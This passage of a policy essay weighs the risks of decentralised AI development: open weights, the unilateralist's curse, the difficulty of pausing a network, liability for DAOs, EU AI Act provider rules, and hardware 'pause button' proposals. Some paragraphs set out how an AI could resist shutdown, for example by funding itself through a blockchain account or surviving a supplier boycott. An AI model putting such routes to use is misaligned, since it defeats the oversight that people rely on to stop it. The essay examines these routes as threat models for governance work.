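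The proof shows that some people would misuse AGI, but not how much damage they would do or whether others could defend themselves. Goertzel and Pitt concede that terrorists could make a dangerous version of an open-source AGI, but they argue that terrorists have made little use of the public instructions for many other dangerous technologies, apparently because few of them have the skill to turn published knowledge into working machines. That was a reasonable observation in 2012, but it is less reassuring about AGI, which could itself supply the missing skill.

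Goertzel and Pitt also appeal to a saying among programmers that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. Finding a bug helps only if people then install the fix. Most users of ordinary software want to, because the bug endangers them, but someone who plans to misuse an AI will keep the unfixed copy. Public scrutiny therefore protects well-meaning users from accidents much better than it protects everyone else from deliberate misuse.

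Some defenders of open models worry more about proprietary ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects proprietary systems to soon mediate everything people read and watch, and considers this a much greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. Publishing a model permanently also means that no company or government can take it away from people who depend on it. LeCun's comparison may well be right for weak models, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve, because the possible harm from misuse grows and a release still can't be undone.

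*Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release instead of a single rule for all models. How open a model is would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe the model has proved to be. A developer might at first offer access only through its own servers, which it can switch off, and publish the weights after a period without serious problems. Someone would have to judge the risk assessment, and a network without an owner would first have to agree on who should do it.

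### One reckless participant is enough

When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about it decides for the whole group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released at most two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

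Suppose 20 laboratories can each release a model that would in fact do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody releases it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The chance that at least one laboratory does so is therefore 64%. In general, it is

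P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is each actor's chance of error and N is the number of actors. To bring the total risk back down to 5%, each of the 20 would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.26%, which means being nearly 20 times as careful as a laboratory that was alone.

The result is completely different if the same laboratories have to vote and a majority decides:

| Laboratories | At least one releases the model by mistake | A majority votes for release by mistake |
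|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically 0 |

Decentralisation makes the group much safer in the last column but much more dangerous in the second-to-last. A project can have both kinds of decentralisation at once. For example, its members might vote on every change to the official model while anyone can download the weights and alter a private copy.

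Both columns assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all have the same information and blind spots, they will all be wrong together 5% of the time, and the risk is 5% whether they vote or act alone. Thinking alike therefore makes the unilateralist's curse less severe, although it weakens Carlson's panel of AGIs.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first. If they can't, each should ask how good the idea is likely to be given that everyone else has rejected it. In one model, a single actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above 0. With four actors, each should wait until its estimate is above 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in the estimates. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*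 (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the others' mistakes no longer matter. More practically, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people defer to existing laws and institutions.

Conformity has drawbacks too. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because it believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether it was wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that independent action does more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a good objection to applying the principle to everything, but it is weaker for AGI, because the benefits of many small successes may not make up for one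 irreversible mistake.

The calculation also leaves out self-interest. A laboratory that expects to make money or beat a rival has another reason to think that release is safe. If the laboratories are equally well informed, the danger is therefore probably greater than the calculated figure.

### Nobody can pause

Bostrom imagines a team whose AI is ready except for its controls, which need another six months of work. If the team is far ahead, it can wait. If many others have almost the same AI, one of them is likely to go ahead without controls, and the careful team loses its lead without preventing the danger. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Open development makes a close race more likely because everyone has the same methods. An open network may also have no one who can order a pause.

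Clifton and colleagues describe an extreme case, an "AI DAO" with no people in it. An AI could sell content it had made, collect the money in its own blockchain account and spend it on more data and computing power. No bank could close the account, and the blockchain would be hard to shut down. They say this may not matter, because nobody knows whether people could shut down an AGI on a company's own servers either. That is true of a very capable AGI that resists, but a weaker system, or one that doesn't resist, would be much easier to stop if it ran in one building.

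A central organisation can also have less power to stop a network than it appears to. When Bittensor's foundation froze the network's blockchain in 2024, miners could still keep their AI models running.

Carlson suggests a way to stop an AGI without a central authority. People and other AIs would sign petitions on a blockchain, and smart contracts would automatically deny the AGI server time, electricity or components. It would work like a consumer boycott, but faster. An AGI that needs help from many others would be vulnerable to it. But if one supplier in a hundred ignored the petition and had enough capacity, the AGI could carry on.

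Pauses might also backfire. Goertzel and Pitt argue that a ban on AGI research would move it from cooperative countries to rogue ones, which might care less about ethics. They add that a secret AI project is much harder to spot than a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from far away. This is less true of today's frontier models than of the AGI they had in mind, because training the largest models still takes huge data centres, but it holds better for models small enough to train over the internet.

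Bostrom gives a better defence of openness. If developers expect to benefit from AGI even if someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety. A binding promise to share the benefits could make a pause easier to agree on. But a single developer could make such a promise, so this is an argument for spreading the income from AGI rather than for decentralising its development.

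### Who pays when a network causes harm

Suppose the ten owners of the crop-disease model tell a farmer that the blight on her crop is harmless, and she loses a harvest worth $300,000. Their smart contract holds $100,000. The farmer needs to know whom she can sue and whether they can pay.

She may first have to find out which AI gave the advice. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, explains that this is difficult because AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, and because what looks like a single agent is often a group of programs running on several models. If one agent read the photograph, a second made the diagnosis and a third wrote the reply, each owner can blame the other two.

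Two American court cases suggest that calling a group a DAO would not protect its members, although neither case involved AI. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for offering leveraged cryptocurrency trading without registering. A company had built the trading software and handed control to the DAO a year earlier. According to the CFTC, the company's founders had told users this would put the business beyond the reach of regulators. The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum.

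Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled by default that it was a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. The ruling has limited value as a precedent because the DAO itself offered no defence. Still, it shows that a court can treat a group of token holders as capable of breaking the law, even if they never registered as a company.

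The CFTC counted token holders as members of the DAO if they had voted even once, and excluded those who had never voted, however many tokens they held. Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's commissioners, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Cautious members of an AI network might likewise stop voting and leave the decisions to people less worried about the law.

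A later case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, was about the liability of individual token holders. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency for staking. Andrew Samuels lost money on its token and argued that Lido should have registered the token as a security. In November 2024 a judge of the same federal court let his claims proceed against Lido as a general partnership. The claims could also proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels had plausibly claimed that they helped run it. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, whose role Samuels had not described in enough detail. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether anyone owed Samuels money.

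General partners are usually personally liable for the partnership's debts, and in California each can be liable for the whole amount. If a court treated the crop-disease group as a partnership, the farmer could take the $100,000 in the contract and then pursue any member for the other $200,000. She would probably choose whoever had the most money and was easiest to find, which might be a homeowner with only 60 of the 1,000 tokens. Members could avoid this by setting up a company or a foundation with limited liability, but then the group would have directors and a registered address.

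Buterin prefers to hold users liable for the harm an AI causes, because they decide what it does and because their liability would encourage developers to build tools that follow instructions rather than agents that act by themselves. But a user may be anonymous or have no money. The companies that run models for others, and the developers who build them, can usually pay more and have more influence over safety. Buterin would also make people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, though a hospital with poor security could be both the victim of an attack and liable for it.

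Buterin points out that none of this would deter a military project, because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces. Liability also relies on the threat of having to pay damages afterwards, so it does little to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

### One provider for a model with many makers

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on a model's "provider", the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name, whether free or paid. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may sometimes be the consortium itself, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

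For Covenant-72B, the provider would therefore most likely be Covenant AI, which organised the training and released the model, rather than the dozens of participants who supplied the chips. Under the guidelines, a language model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and Covenant-72B's took about 4.8 × 10²³. Providers of such models must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but they are excused from some of the paperwork if the model has a free and open licence. The strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to models classed as a systemic risk under the Act. A model is presumed to be one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times Covenant-72B's total.

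Someone who downloads the model and changes it can become the provider of the new version. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the changes use more than a third of the computation used for the original, here about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Changes below that threshold could still make the model far more dangerous, since removing a model's safety training takes very little computation.

The rule works quite well for today's decentralised training because every large run has had an organiser, but it would be much harder to apply to a patchwork AGI. There might be a provider with duties for each agent but no one who had put the whole group on the market or had to check what it could do. The Act also does not compensate victims, so the farmer could report the provider to the authorities but would still need to sue someone under national law.

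### A brake that is also a centre of power

A body set up to halt dangerous networks or compensate victims would bring back some of the central control that decentralisation was supposed to remove. A body that can halt a dangerous network can also halt a harmless one, perhaps to silence critics or help a competitor, and one that compensates victims has to collect money and decide who deserves it.

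Singh and colleagues face this problem when they consider how to stop malicious participants who hide behind anonymity. They propose a network of "super-nodes" with large resources to enforce the rules without compromising decentralisation. But only someone with a lot of hardware could run a super-node, and those who did would have power over everyone else. This would be less dangerous than a single enforcer, provided the super-nodes had different owners who couldn't easily act together.

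Buterin has made the most specific proposal for a limited pause on AI. Manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that he recommended such a "pause button" again in December 2025, as an alternative to Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres.

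The most important limit is that the signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could stop either all the machines or none. They could not shut down only one country's data centres, and anyone who abused the power would also stop their own side's computers.

But all three bodies must sign, so each has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes produce the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one mistaken member can block something good. They give the United Nations Security Council as an example. To see how much the number of signatures matters, suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign by mistake in a normal week, and a 20% chance of signing when it should not in a real emergency.

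| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year | Chance that the machines keep running in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 1.5% | 10% |
| Any one | less than 0.01% | 49% |

Of the three versions, Buterin's is the most likely to stop a real danger but also the most likely to raise a false alarm. The bodies could reduce false alarms by signing a few weeks ahead, but a halt would then take longer to take effect. Requiring two signatures might be a reasonable compromise, and would also prevent any one body from threatening to stop the world's computers to get its way. Like those for Carlson's AGIs, these figures depend on the bodies making their mistakes independently. They would be too optimistic if all three relied on the same intelligence report.

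The other proposals limit the power to intervene in different ways:

| Proposal | Who can intervene | What limits their power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signatures (Buterin) | Three international bodies | They must stop every machine or none | Consumer machines keep running |
| Locked code (Carlson) | A large group of AGIs | Many must agree | The AGIs may share a flaw, and others may rediscover the code |
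| Boycott by petition (Carlson) | Anyone who supplies resources | Each supplier controls only its own | A few suppliers can keep an AGI going |
| Liability (Buterin) | Courts | Laws, evidence and appeals | It comes after the harm |

These measures cover different dangers, so a society could use several at once, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend for networks of agents. Liability suits the farmer's case, where the harm is limited and a court has time to examine the evidence. It would be of little use against an AGI that was copying itself between data centres, and stopping that would require the brake. The brake would not reach a project like Pluralis-8B, which was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, but models of that size are also much less likely to need an emergency halt.

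The power to award compensation is harder to limit than the power to order a halt. Buterin's three bodies need to answer only one question each week, and the answer applies to everyone equally. Whoever compensates victims has to decide in each case whether the harm was real, which AI caused it and how much to pay. A smart contract could hold the money but could not make those judgements. Courts already make them, under rules that allow the losing side to appeal, but victims can use the courts only if the network has a member or legal entity they can find and sue.
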